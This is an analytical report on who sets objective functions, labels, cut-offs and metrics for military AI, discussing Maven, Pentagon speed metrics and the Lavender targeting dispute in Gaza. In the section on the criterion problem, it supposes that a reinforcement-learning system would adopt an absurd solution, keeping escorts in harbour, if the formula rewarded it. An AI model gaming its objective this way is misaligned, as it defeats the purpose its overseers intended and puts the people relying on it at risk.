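# Evaluation criteria in military AI: who sets the objective function for lethal and strategic systems, and how disagreement over it is handled

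## What an evaluation criterion is in a military learning system

An evaluation criterion is any standard by which people score a system's output, in training, in testing or in use. Armed forces now rely on learning systems, which are software that learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. They use these systems to find targets in drone video, guide weapons, draft plans and simulate hypothetical wars. Every learning system needs a criterion, because training means repeatedly adjusting the software to improve its score. The formula that engineers set the software to maximise or minimise is called the objective function. In reinforcement learning, where the software learns by trial and error, engineers build this formula from rewards, which add points for good results and deduct them for bad ones.

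Someone has to decide what counts as a good result. That decision is partly about engineering and partly about what matters in war, such as how bad it is to hit the wrong lorry, how harmful an hour's delay is, and which buildings must not be hit whatever the gain. Officers, lawyers, officials, suppliers and allied governments answer these questions differently, and a training run can use only one set of answers.

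### Five places where judgement enters

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the targeting software of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025). It is a decision-support system, which means it recommends targets, plans or actions for a person to approve or reject. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Satellites, drones, radar and signals intelligence feed the platform; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. The user selects one, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering the attack from the same screen. In the first 24 hours of the war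 in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets, which required someone to decide beforehand what makes a target top priority.

Human choices enter such a system early, through the labels. A label is the answer, such as "military vehicle", that a person attaches to a training example and the system learns to reproduce. Maven's training set held at least 4 million images of military objects labeled by human annotators, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. A warship is easy to label, but a photograph of a pickup truck carrying four men with rifles does not settle whether the truck should count as military or civilian. The model then applies whatever rule the annotators'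 instructions set to every truck it processes.

A vision model returns a score, so somebody must also choose the cut-off above which the output counts as a yes and the yellow box appears. Armies set such cut-offs on paper long before they had the software. Their "target selection standards" specify how accurate and how recent a report must be before anyone attacks; a report that falls short counts only as an indicator. The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) includes a sample matrix of these standards, a sample list of high-payoff targets, and a tool for scoring a target's value. The manual calls targeting "a command responsibility".

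Ranking the strike options requires weights, which are numbers that set how much each outcome counts relative to the others in a combined score. Given the same facts, different weights can move the top ranking from the nearest aircraft to the one with fuel to spare. The same arithmetic can assign values to lives and targets, where far more is at stake.

The designer needs a constraint for anything nobody wants to trade away. A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, however much crossing it would raise the score. It differs from a very heavy weight, because a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a weight. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may shoot, are an older, written form of constraint. Maven's screen outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The outline alone is only a warning to the person looking at it. It becomes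 a constraint when the software bars the outlined site from a strike list.

The last of these is the acceptance test, a trial with a pass mark that a system must reach before a force starts using it. People choose the test cases and the pass mark, and those choices strongly affect the result. An assessment of Maven that CSIS quotes, made during a US Army exercise series in 2023 and 2024, found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war cell, which had more than 2,000. That is a striking result for output per person. A trial of how often Maven labelled objects correctly would measure accuracy instead, and a system could do well on one trial and badly on the other.

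The person who approves each target does not remake these five choices. The reporter Katrina Manson, whose account of Maven appears in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged anything. This is only one man's experience, but Manson also reports that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once the military added language models. At that rate, most of the judging must have been done before a target reaches the approver.

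### Lethal systems, strategic systems and language models

In this report, a lethal system is one whose output is a target or an attack. Examples are Maven's targeting functions and autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them. A strategic system's output is a plan, a forecast or advice, as in campaign planning, wargaming and the support of leaders in a crisis. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides military AI into more categories, namely decision support, autonomous weapons, support for operations and office work, and warns that a criticism of one type of system often fails to apply to another.

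For evaluation, the difference is whether anyone can check the answer. An analyst can often find out whether an object in a drone video is a rocket launcher, but nobody can look up whether a blockade was the right response to a crisis that happened once. The boundary between the two kinds is also shifting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven was spreading from intelligence work into the disposition of forces, modelling and simulation, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. The same software may soon include criteria that a staff chose for finding vehicles and criteria for deciding where to position an army.

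Language models complicate the scheme of five places. A vision model for Maven learns a narrow task from labelled military images, whereas a language model learns from web text, books and code. Its supplier trains it to predict text, then trains it further on ratings of its answers, often against written principles. The customer adds instructions in ordinary words. When such a model ranks one course of action (a candidate plan for a commander to choose or reject) above another, no officer can look up the weight it gave to civilian risk. The training formulas scored general text and answers, not air campaigns. No single formula contains the finished model's criteria, so users have to test the model to discover them. CSIS describes models helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In these uses, much of the criterion therefore comes from the supplier's training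 choices.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and developed the argument further in a journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Data are what sensors and reports bring in. Prediction fills in missing information, including about the present, so identifying a blur as a launcher counts as a prediction. Judgement specifies payoffs, meaning how good or bad each result of each action would be. A weather forecast, for example, predicts the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet, which is a judgement. Action carries out the choice. The split resembles the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) that officers know. In this account, machine learning has made prediction easier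 but has not done the same for judgement.

The economics underneath can be written in a line. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a decision maker picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world *θ*. A prediction *s* narrows the odds to *F*(*θ*|*s*), and the best action is the one that maximises

∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ*|*s*).

Better AI improves *F*. Textbooks take the payoff function *u* as given, but Agrawal and his co-authors treat learning it as work that takes time and effort. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The decision is trivial if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it has to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and by paying a thief.

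The probability cut-off above which a system nominates a vehicle as a target implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is military, *a* the loss from passing over a real target, and *b* the loss from nominating a civilian one. Nominating has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*b* is less than *pa*, that is, when *p* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a wrong nomination is nine times as bad as a miss, the cut-off should be 0.9; if the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5. An engineer who sets it at 0.5 because that is the software's default has therefore treated the two errors as equally bad, probably without noticing.

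This leads to Goldfarb and Lindsay's main claim, that easier prediction raises the demand for judgement and makes it more valuable. Someone has to decide how much it matters whether each new prediction is right or wrong. They compare prediction and judgement to bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter because the two go together. The model of Agrawal and colleagues shows the limits of this claim. Prediction helps judgement because people who can predict their situation need to think through only that one. If judgement is so easy that they have already thought through every situation, prediction and judgement become substitutes. And once people have made a certain kind of decision often enough, others can study those decisions and program a machine to make them.

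The model leaves judgement to humans on the assumption that an AI cannot work out a utility function that resides with people. That assumption is dated, because developers now routinely try to do this by fitting reward models to people's choices between answers. But someone still chooses whose preferences the fitted function copies.

How far a machine can take over a task then depends on two things, the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay cross them in a table:

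| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

The dangerous cell is the top right, where the machine has a clear goal but poor information, and an autonomous weapon may fire on civilians or its own side. However, classing targeting as "defined judgement" overstates how well defined it is. It looks defined only after someone has set the labels and the cut-off, and people dispute both.

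*Regulating Autonomous Agents Facing Conflicting Objectives* draws on British experiments that give some evidence of what "difficult" means in the bottom row. The experiments suggest that experienced commanders usually act as if they were maximising expected utility, but that their apparent rationality often disappears when the aims of the immediate mission conflict with those of the wider campaign. A designer who hoped to copy the payoffs from good officers' decisions would find those payoffs least consistent in such conflicts, where they are most needed.

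### Why institutions matter

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that defined judgements come from stable institutions. Commercial AI works well where there are shared standards, enforceable rules and settled expectations about what everyone wants, and war disrupts all of these. Lindsay compares combat with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. One is clear feedback on definable goals, but goals in war are ambiguous and contested, and armies fall back on measuring their own performance. Another is that the thing to be learned should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as many expect, it undermines a condition of its own success. War most easily meets the condition of tolerance for error, but not in a nuclear operation or a hostage rescue.

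So Lindsay expected automation to do best in the parts of military life that most resemble peace, such as logistics and personnel, and told readers to prepare for disappointment elsewhere. Maven's record in Iran seems to conflict with that, at least in the volume of targets. The theory can explain much of that record, because targeting is among the most bureaucratic things an army does. The U.S. Army manual even includes sample slides for the board that coordinates it. European forces have reached a similar position through practice, and *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) recommends that they give priority to adapting organisation and procedure. But a procedure can make judgement uniform without making it correct, and counting the targets struck does not distinguish uniform judgement from correct judgement.

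### Who judges, and when

Power shifts upwards when people can specify their judgement in advance. If a commander can state exactly which conditions call for which action, that one judgement covers thousands of cases and leaves subordinates little to decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a medical comparison. If a disease has one standard treatment, whoever programs the system could decide the response, leaving the doctor little to recommend. The right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so someone has to judge each case when the prediction comes in. In an armed force, the person making that judgement may be very junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite General Charles Krulak's "strategic corporal", whose small decisions have large political effects, and expect the corporal of the AI age to assess the machine's data and purpose on the spot.

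The idea of having people make the value judgments while a machine does the optimising dates back to at least the 1960s. *JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1967) reviewed work on a system for dispatching a limited number of aircraft in response to requests for close air support. Trained staff would assign a value to each request in real time, and the system would maximise expected utility.

Spreading judgement across many people lets more of them block or distort a decision, and divides responsibility so widely that no one can be held to account. If judgement is instead fixed at the top, an opponent who knows what the system scores can exploit it by changing tactics until the training data no longer fit, or by presenting targets so morally fraught that people no longer agree on the original payoffs.

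Goldfarb and Lindsay leave open, for any given system, "who makes the motivating judgments and when". With a tool like Maven, the people who might make them work for different employers and may act years apart. They include an annotator following a labelling guide, a supplier's engineer tuning a model before anyone knows which war it will be used in, an official signing off a test, a staff officer changing a cut-off under pressure, and a targeter with a few seconds to decide.

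## Choosing what to measure

Software cannot directly score military aims such as protecting shipping, wearing down an enemy or holding a coast. Before anyone can set a label or a cut-off, people have to choose a proxy measure, which is something countable that stands in for the aim. They pick an event they can record, such as a ship arriving or an aircraft crashing, and decide which cases to include. They often divide the count by something else, such as the number of attacks or the money spent. Two proxies for the same aim can rank the same options in opposite orders, so the choice of proxy may determine the answer before any optimisation begins.

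### Guns on merchant ships

During the Second World War, scientists in Britain and the United States began using counts and calculations to advise commanders, which became known as operations research. One dispute they took up concerned anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns were expensive, other units wanted them, and they seemed to hit very little. According to *OR in the Atlantic*, an account on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the first analysis found that the enemy plane came down in only 4% of attacks, so by that measure the guns were better used elsewhere.

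The analysts then realised that they had counted the wrong thing, because the guns were there to protect the ship. Even a gunner who misses can keep a pilot at a distance and spoil his aim. In level-bombing attacks, a ship had a 10% chance of sinking if it fired, compared with 25% if it did not. The results for dive-bombing were similar, and the merchant ships kept their guns.

In a hundred attacks, the guns brought down about four aircraft and saved about fifteen ships. Both calculations covered the same guns and attacks. The comparison used combat records rather than a controlled trial, so some of the fifteen may reflect better crews or earlier warning on the ships that fired. But that bias would have to explain nearly the whole difference for the guns to look useless when judged by ships saved.

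Convoys raised a similar problem. Naval Gazing explains that the share of ships lost was the figure that mattered, and by that measure large convoys were clearly better. Attacks sank about the same number of ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so counting the ships sunk made large convoys seem no safer. But if three ships are sunk in either case, a convoy of 30 loses a tenth of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses a twentieth. Large convoys were also only slightly easier for a submarine to find.

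Counting ships saved also let analysts compare very different activities. For the second half of 1942, they estimated how many ships were saved by each hundred flights of anti-submarine aircraft around Britain. Flights to protect convoys already under threat saved about 30, while routine escort of every convoy saved about three. Patrols that hunted submarines in the Bay of Biscay saved four or five, and raids on the submarines' repair bases saved about one. Counting submarines sunk would not have allowed this comparison, because an escort can save a convoy without sinking anything.

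### The criterion problem

Hitch (1953), an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, used the term "criterion problem" for the general difficulty of choosing what to measure. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, he complained that analysts mostly "solved" it by adopting the first plausible payoff function they thought of.

McKean (1953) explained in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* why every criterion is imperfect. A government would like to maximise welfare, and a firm its profit over many uncertain years. Nobody can calculate either, so analysts use a "proximate" indicator that they hope moves in the same direction. McKean illustrated the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judged a chase by how fast he was closing on the car. This had worked well enough in every earlier chase, but one day the driver suddenly accelerated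 out of sight. The policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong with it.

Large organisations face a further difficulty because they divide up decisions. Each department chooses among the options within its reach and scores them by its own measure, which McKean called sub-optimisation. This is unavoidable, since nobody can compare every possible use of every resource at once. But a department can raise its own score while the organisation does worse. A foreman who minimises rejected parts may reduce the firm's profit, and a government office may judge itself by letters written per typist. Departments also tend to leave out costs and benefits that fall on other departments. McKean's remedy was for the lower unit to use the criterion its superiors would choose if they examined the problem themselves.

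Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, applied this to a naval example. If planners score the screen of warships around a convoy by the probability that it stops submarines from getting through, they can earn a nearly perfect score by keeping every ship in harbour. If a rule forbids that, the best answer becomes an extremely dense screen, which uses so many escorts that few convoys can sail. Another rule could forbid that too, but Hitch advised caution about any criterion that repeatedly needs new constraints to prevent absurd results. Here the criterion had to include the flow of shipping across the Atlantic, because that was the reason for having escorts.

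A human planner would dismiss the harbour solution, but a reinforcement-learning system would adopt it if the formula rewarded it. Hitch's warning applies to constraints that only repair a badly chosen score, such as a rule against staying in harbour. It does not apply to a ban on striking hospitals, which protects something nobody wants to trade away.

Hitch also wrote that, in his experience, results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, although analysts spent most of their effort on the model. He criticised analysts who avoided choosing a criterion, either by letting the customer pick it or by running the calculation with every criterion they could think of and then taking something like a majority vote. Cheap computing has made the second practice easier, but analysts still cannot find out which criterion fits the aim by running more of them.

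### Why ratios mislead

McKean was particularly suspicious of ratios. Suppose system A destroys 10 targets for $1 million and system B destroys 100 for $20 million, so A costs half as much per target. If the mission requires destroying 80 targets and the force can buy only one A, it needs B, because A would leave 70 of them standing. If the force could buy eight copies of A for $8 million, A would be the right choice. Cost per target is therefore a safe guide only when the buyer can scale each option up or down at the same cost per target.

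McKean thought the right criterion, in general terms, is gains minus costs. If destroying one target is worth *v* million dollars, A's net gain in millions is 10*v* − 1 and B's is 100*v* − 20. B is better when 90*v* exceeds 19, which means destroying a target is worth more than about $211,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost | $1 million | $20 million |
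| Cost per target | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Net gain if a target is worth $150,000 | $0.5 million | −$5 million |
| Net gain if a target is worth $500,000 | $4 million | $30 million |

The ratio favours A whatever a target is worth. This is convenient because nobody has to state *v*, but the decision depends on *v*. When people cannot agree on a value, they can fix the task instead, at 80 targets, say, and look for the cheapest way to do it. McKean thought this was often satisfactory, but he warned that a sensible task usually has several dimensions. An oil company comparing ways of storing fuel, for example, would care about gum, sediment, colour and ash as well as price.

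In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, the RAND economists Hitch and McKean (1960) treated military policy as a matter of using limited resources efficiently, from the national budget down to the individual defence department. But they wrote that there is no all-purpose criterion, because the right test depends on the available options, what the decision maker must take as given and what can be measured. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, quotes that passage and goes further, arguing that the problem of choosing criteria has no general solution. Watts concedes that this may be impossible to prove and supports it with cases, including the Battle of the Atlantic. The Allies' most critical measure in that battle was monthly tonnage sunk, which in late 1942 made it look as if Germany was close to cutting Britain's supply line. Watts finds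 that the facts do not support this, and that the totals give little insight into why the Allies won.

### The body count in Vietnam

A proxy can also change how people behave when their work is judged by it, as the body count did in Vietnam. The war had few front lines, so captured ground was a poor measure of progress. US commanders pursued attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them, so counting enemy dead seemed the natural way to track it.

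Officers knew that their superiors judged them by body count. Units inflated their estimates and reported dead civilians as enemy fighters. The measure also gave commanders a reason to seek kills and little reason to spend months guarding a village. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons. An Army inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

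Even an accurate count of enemy losses would have been a poor guide. The attrition strategy depended on how many more losses the leaders in Hanoi were willing to accept, which the count could not show.

### What the Pentagon counts now

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ordered measures to match. Seven lead projects must report every month on "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time", broadly how fast new software reaches its users and how long each round of work takes. The chief digital and AI office, which sets these metrics, also ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Hegseth wants suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. (The strategy also asks for benchmarks of model "objectivity",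 which belong with the demands that governments place on suppliers.)

Under the strategy, decisions about which AI efforts to fund and which capabilities to retire are to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". The speed figures go into the monthly reports, but the strategy does not tie funding to them directly.

Hegseth also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. In AI research the word usually means that a system pursues what people want from it, though officials also use it for agreement between offices. If Hegseth means it in the AI sense, he is giving the risk of delay more weight than the risk of error.

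A simple comparison shows the assumption behind that weight. Let *d* be the harm done by waiting a month for more tests, *q* the chance that the tests reveal a serious fault, and *h* the harm avoided by fixing it. Waiting is worthwhile when *qh* is greater than *d*. If *q* is 5%, *h* has to be more than 20 times *d*. A fault in an office assistant that drafts letters will rarely do that much harm, but a fault in Agent Network, a project that covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", easily could. Hegseth's sentence applies the same answer to both. Its best defence is that the department has long leaned towards delay, and that a blunt instruction may be the only way to correct this.

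Project Agincourt, which Hegseth started in September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, has its own measures. The government technology news site MeriTalk describes a 19 October letter from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* reports that they require every dollar to reduce cost or risk. They intend to judge success by how quickly scalable solutions reach operational problems. Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems expand and which lose funding.

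### The case for speed and cost

These measures address real failures. A weapon can pass every review and still be useless to the people who receive it, or reach them after the enemy has adapted. West and Strasiser promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and say that commanders must be able to use them in combat. They also argue that US power has rested since the Cold War on a few sophisticated, expensive weapons, and that events have disrupted that model. A force that expects to lose many drones has good reason to care what each one costs.

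*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, makes the same case about procurement in general. It argues that US buyers favour measures of capability, such as accuracy and reliability, over operational ones, such as cost per effect, time to field an improvement and pace of production. If adversaries improve their systems faster, a more accurate weapon may arrive too late to matter. The article recommends making cost per effect a decision metric, prototyping faster under ethical checks, and running controlled experiments on the battlefield.

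Simple published measures also help with accountability. A project leader who has to report a delivery date every month cannot easily hide a stalled programme, and tying budgets to use gives officials a reason to drop software that nobody opens.

### Testing the measures

Project Agincourt's requirement to reduce cost doesn't specify what the buyer should divide the cost by. If buyers take it to mean cost per kill, they are using a ratio again, and system A would score best. Cost per kill also treats all kills as equal. Suppose a drone unit can destroy twenty supply lorries for $10,000 each or one air-defence radar for $500,000. By cost per kill, the lorries are fifty times better, even if the radar is keeping every friendly aircraft out of the area. Hitch would not have objected to using money as a measure, since he guessed that analysts went wrong more often by avoiding it than by using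 it. The weakness is that dividing by kills treats them as the mission's objective.

Counting risk corrects part of this, if "risk" means danger to the force's own side. The guns on merchant ships would have failed on cost per kill but easily passed on risk. However, the requirement, as reported, joins cost and risk with "or". Taken literally, it would accept both a cheap weapon that exposes more US troops to danger and a costly one that protects them, and it gives no rule for choosing between them.

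The reported requirement does not mention civilians. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, published before the letter, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argued that focusing exclusively on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. A supporter of the new measures can correctly reply that the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply, but those constraints only rule out unlawful attacks. If two weapons are lawful and one kills fewer bystanders, cost per kill gives the buyer no reason to prefer that one.

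The speed measures raise McKean's problem of burdens that fall on someone else. A developer who releases software early gets credit for a short cycle, but testers have to repeat their trials, units have to retrain, and an operator may discover the remaining faults in combat. The 30-day target makes this worse, because tests of the previous model are weak evidence about its replacement. Hegseth's strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and to assess the risk of civilian harm. The offices doing that work would have measured the burdens that cycle time leaves out.

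Use is a better measure when people are free to refuse. If analysts keep returning to a tool they could ignore, it probably helps them. But under the same strategy, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI have their funding reviewed, which gives units a reason to use it whether or not it helps. Measuring use would also count the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" on Maven's suggestions as a heavy user.

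McKean saw a similar limit in the Pentagon's internal markets of the 1950s. If soldiers buy their uniforms from an allowance, they take better care of them, as the department wants. If they bought rifles and grenades from the same allowance, they might save money in ways the department would regret. Hegseth hopes that usage and impact figures will let "market dynamics" steer the AI budget. That could work for office software, where the user feels most of the benefit and harm, but the people who suffer from a targeting tool's mistakes are usually not its users.

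Mission impact is the measure closest to what McKean wanted, because it shows whether a system helped achieve the larger aim. It is also the hardest to define, and the strategy leaves the definition to the chief digital and AI office. Usage is easier to measure because software records it automatically, while people have to argue about impact. If the two measures carry similar weight in the budget, usage is likely to dominate.

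Even with combat evidence, someone still has to choose what to measure. The finding that merchant ships shot down 4% of their attackers came from combat, and it pointed to the wrong decision. Small trials can also mislead by chance. A drone with a true hit rate of only 63% would hit its target in five trials out of five about one time in ten (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.1), so a perfect record over five trials is weak grounds for ordering thousands.

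West and Strasiser's plan includes a way to avoid using the ratio. They want each regional commander to choose a different mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe pose different problems. A Pacific commander could state how many ships the force must be able to stop, how quickly, and at what risk to crews and bystanders, then ask for the cheapest mix that meets those requirements. In the earlier example, where the mission needed 80 targets destroyed, a buyer using this method would have chosen system B.

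## Target definitions, cut-offs and limits on civilian harm

An objective such as destroying 80 targets at the lowest cost depends on how a target is defined. For a targeting aid, people have to define who or what counts as a target, choose the software's training examples, set the score at which it nominates a target, and decide how many civilian deaths a strike may be expected to cause. Different people often make these decisions, and changing one alters the effect of the others.

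The main public dispute over such values concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham's (2024) investigation *‘Lavender’*, for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war. They described software that rated how likely people were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

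The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this. In an official account first published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and calls the claim that IDF tools select targets autonomously "completely false". Under IDF procedures, an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the press claims without access to the systems.

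Abraham obtained footage of a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the dispute began, by the colonel who headed the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The colonel described a system that learned the features of known militants and rated other people by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that humans take the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that a ranking and a cut-off existed, but not the claim that officers skipped checks. It is hard to reconcile with the military's statement to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), in which the military denies using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

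### Who counts as a target

Israel's written definition of a target follows the law of war. The IDF lets analysts designate members of an organised armed group, people who take a direct part in hostilities, and objects that make an effective contribution to military action. But software that learns from examples cannot learn from a written definition, so someone has to decide which real people serve as examples of it.

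According to Abraham, the army had previously reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. After 7 October it extended the term to members of Hamas's military wing of any rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and the army had not routinely tracked the junior members. This policy change created the need for automation, and a data science team then had to find examples of people about whom intelligence officers knew little.

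In many cases it was unclear who counted as an operative. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term covered someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or someone who has left the organisation. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

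A doubtful example does more damage in training data than on an ordinary list of suspects. An analyst who wrongly lists one rescue worker endangers that person, but software trained on rescue workers' communications gives a higher rating to everyone who communicates as they do. Abraham's source made this point and said it holds even if one considers the ministry's employees legitimate targets. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, likewise warns that such systems are only as reliable as their datasets and labels.

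Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to treat a person as a civilian when that person's status is in doubt. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but a labelling guide could adopt the same rule. If annotators can choose only "militant" or "civilian", their labels don't show how unsure they were. Designers can add an "unresolved" label, keep those people out of the militant examples, and refer similar cases to an analyst. This shortens the target list and gives analysts more work, which is a problem for an army that adopted the software to find more targets with less analyst time.

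### What a cut-off implies

The rule for nominating vehicles applies to people too. Striking has a lower expected loss than not striking only when the probability that the person is a fighter exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the loss from missing a real target and *b* is the loss from striking a civilian.

By the same rule, anyone who sets a cut-off of *c* is treating a wrong strike as *c*/(1 − *c*) times as bad as a miss. A cut-off of 0.99 implies a ratio of 99, 0.9 implies 9, and 0.8 implies 4. Lowering the cut-off by just 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8, more than halves the weight given to killing a civilian by mistake, relative to a miss.

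The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that nine in ten people who score 0.9 are fighters. A rating from 1 to 100, such as Abraham's sources describe, may rank people without giving the probability that each is a fighter. If so, someone has to check a sample of people at each score level to find out what ratio a given cut-off implies.

Abraham's sources said the cut-off varied. A senior officer, B., said that the army lowered it on days without enough highly rated targets, and that superiors constantly pressed for more targets. When the cut-off was lowered, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

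Under the formula, a more dangerous enemy raises *a* and so justifies a lower cut-off. Running out of high-scoring people does not justify one, because it changes neither the harm of killing a civilian nor the benefit of stopping a fighter. A quota fixes the number of targets, so the cut-off has to fall until enough people pass it. The pressure for more targets may have come from the top of the government. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. In that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

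What happens after a nomination matters as much as the cut-off. A low cut-off is sensible if a high score only prompts an analyst to open a file, because a wrong nomination wastes an hour and missing someone is worse. But if a high score leads almost directly to a bombing, a wrong nomination may kill a family. The same cut-off could therefore be defensible if the Israeli military's account is right, but not if Abraham's is.

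Much of the argument is therefore about the roughly 20 seconds that B. reported spending on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The military replies that its directives require an independent examination by an analyst. Both could be true, since written rules can differ from the daily practice B. describes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

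Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort judgement, so this is a serious argument, but it compares the software only with a bad human check. Another officer thought analysts should spend their time only on senior commanders, and accepted a margin of error for junior militants. Analysts' time is scarce in war, but missing a junior militant does less harm than missing a commander, so *a* is smaller and the cut-off should be higher. Other people also bear the harm from mistakes made to save the army time.

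Published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for acting on a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, imagines a commander with 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike that such a model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The commander cannot tell whether 0.94 is high enough without knowing how the ally calibrated the score and how serious each kind of error would be. The article suggests that the operator read out the score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and that a second officer approve strikes above a set level of expected harm. It also argues that an army using such tools at scale needs a clear procedure whether Lavender's error rate was 10% or 1%. An army does need one at either rate, but the difference matters a great deal for judging what happened in Gaza.

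### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a system that rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter can put many civilians on a target list, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. For example, a city might have 20,000 fighters and 980,000 civilians among its one million adults. Software that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians would list 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so about 35% of the people on the list would be civilians.

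The share of fighters in the population is called the base rate. If it changes while the software stays the same, the quality of the list changes a great deal:

| Fighters among one million adults | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% |

If a supplier runs the acceptance test for this software on a group in which half the people are fighters, only about 1% of those the software flags will be civilians. An official who relies on that result to approve the software for a whole city would be badly misled, even if the supplier reported the test honestly.

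A claim that a system is "90% accurate" could mean several things. Abraham reports that Lavender's figure came from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system. Because the sample came from the people Lavender had selected, the figure already takes the base rate into account.

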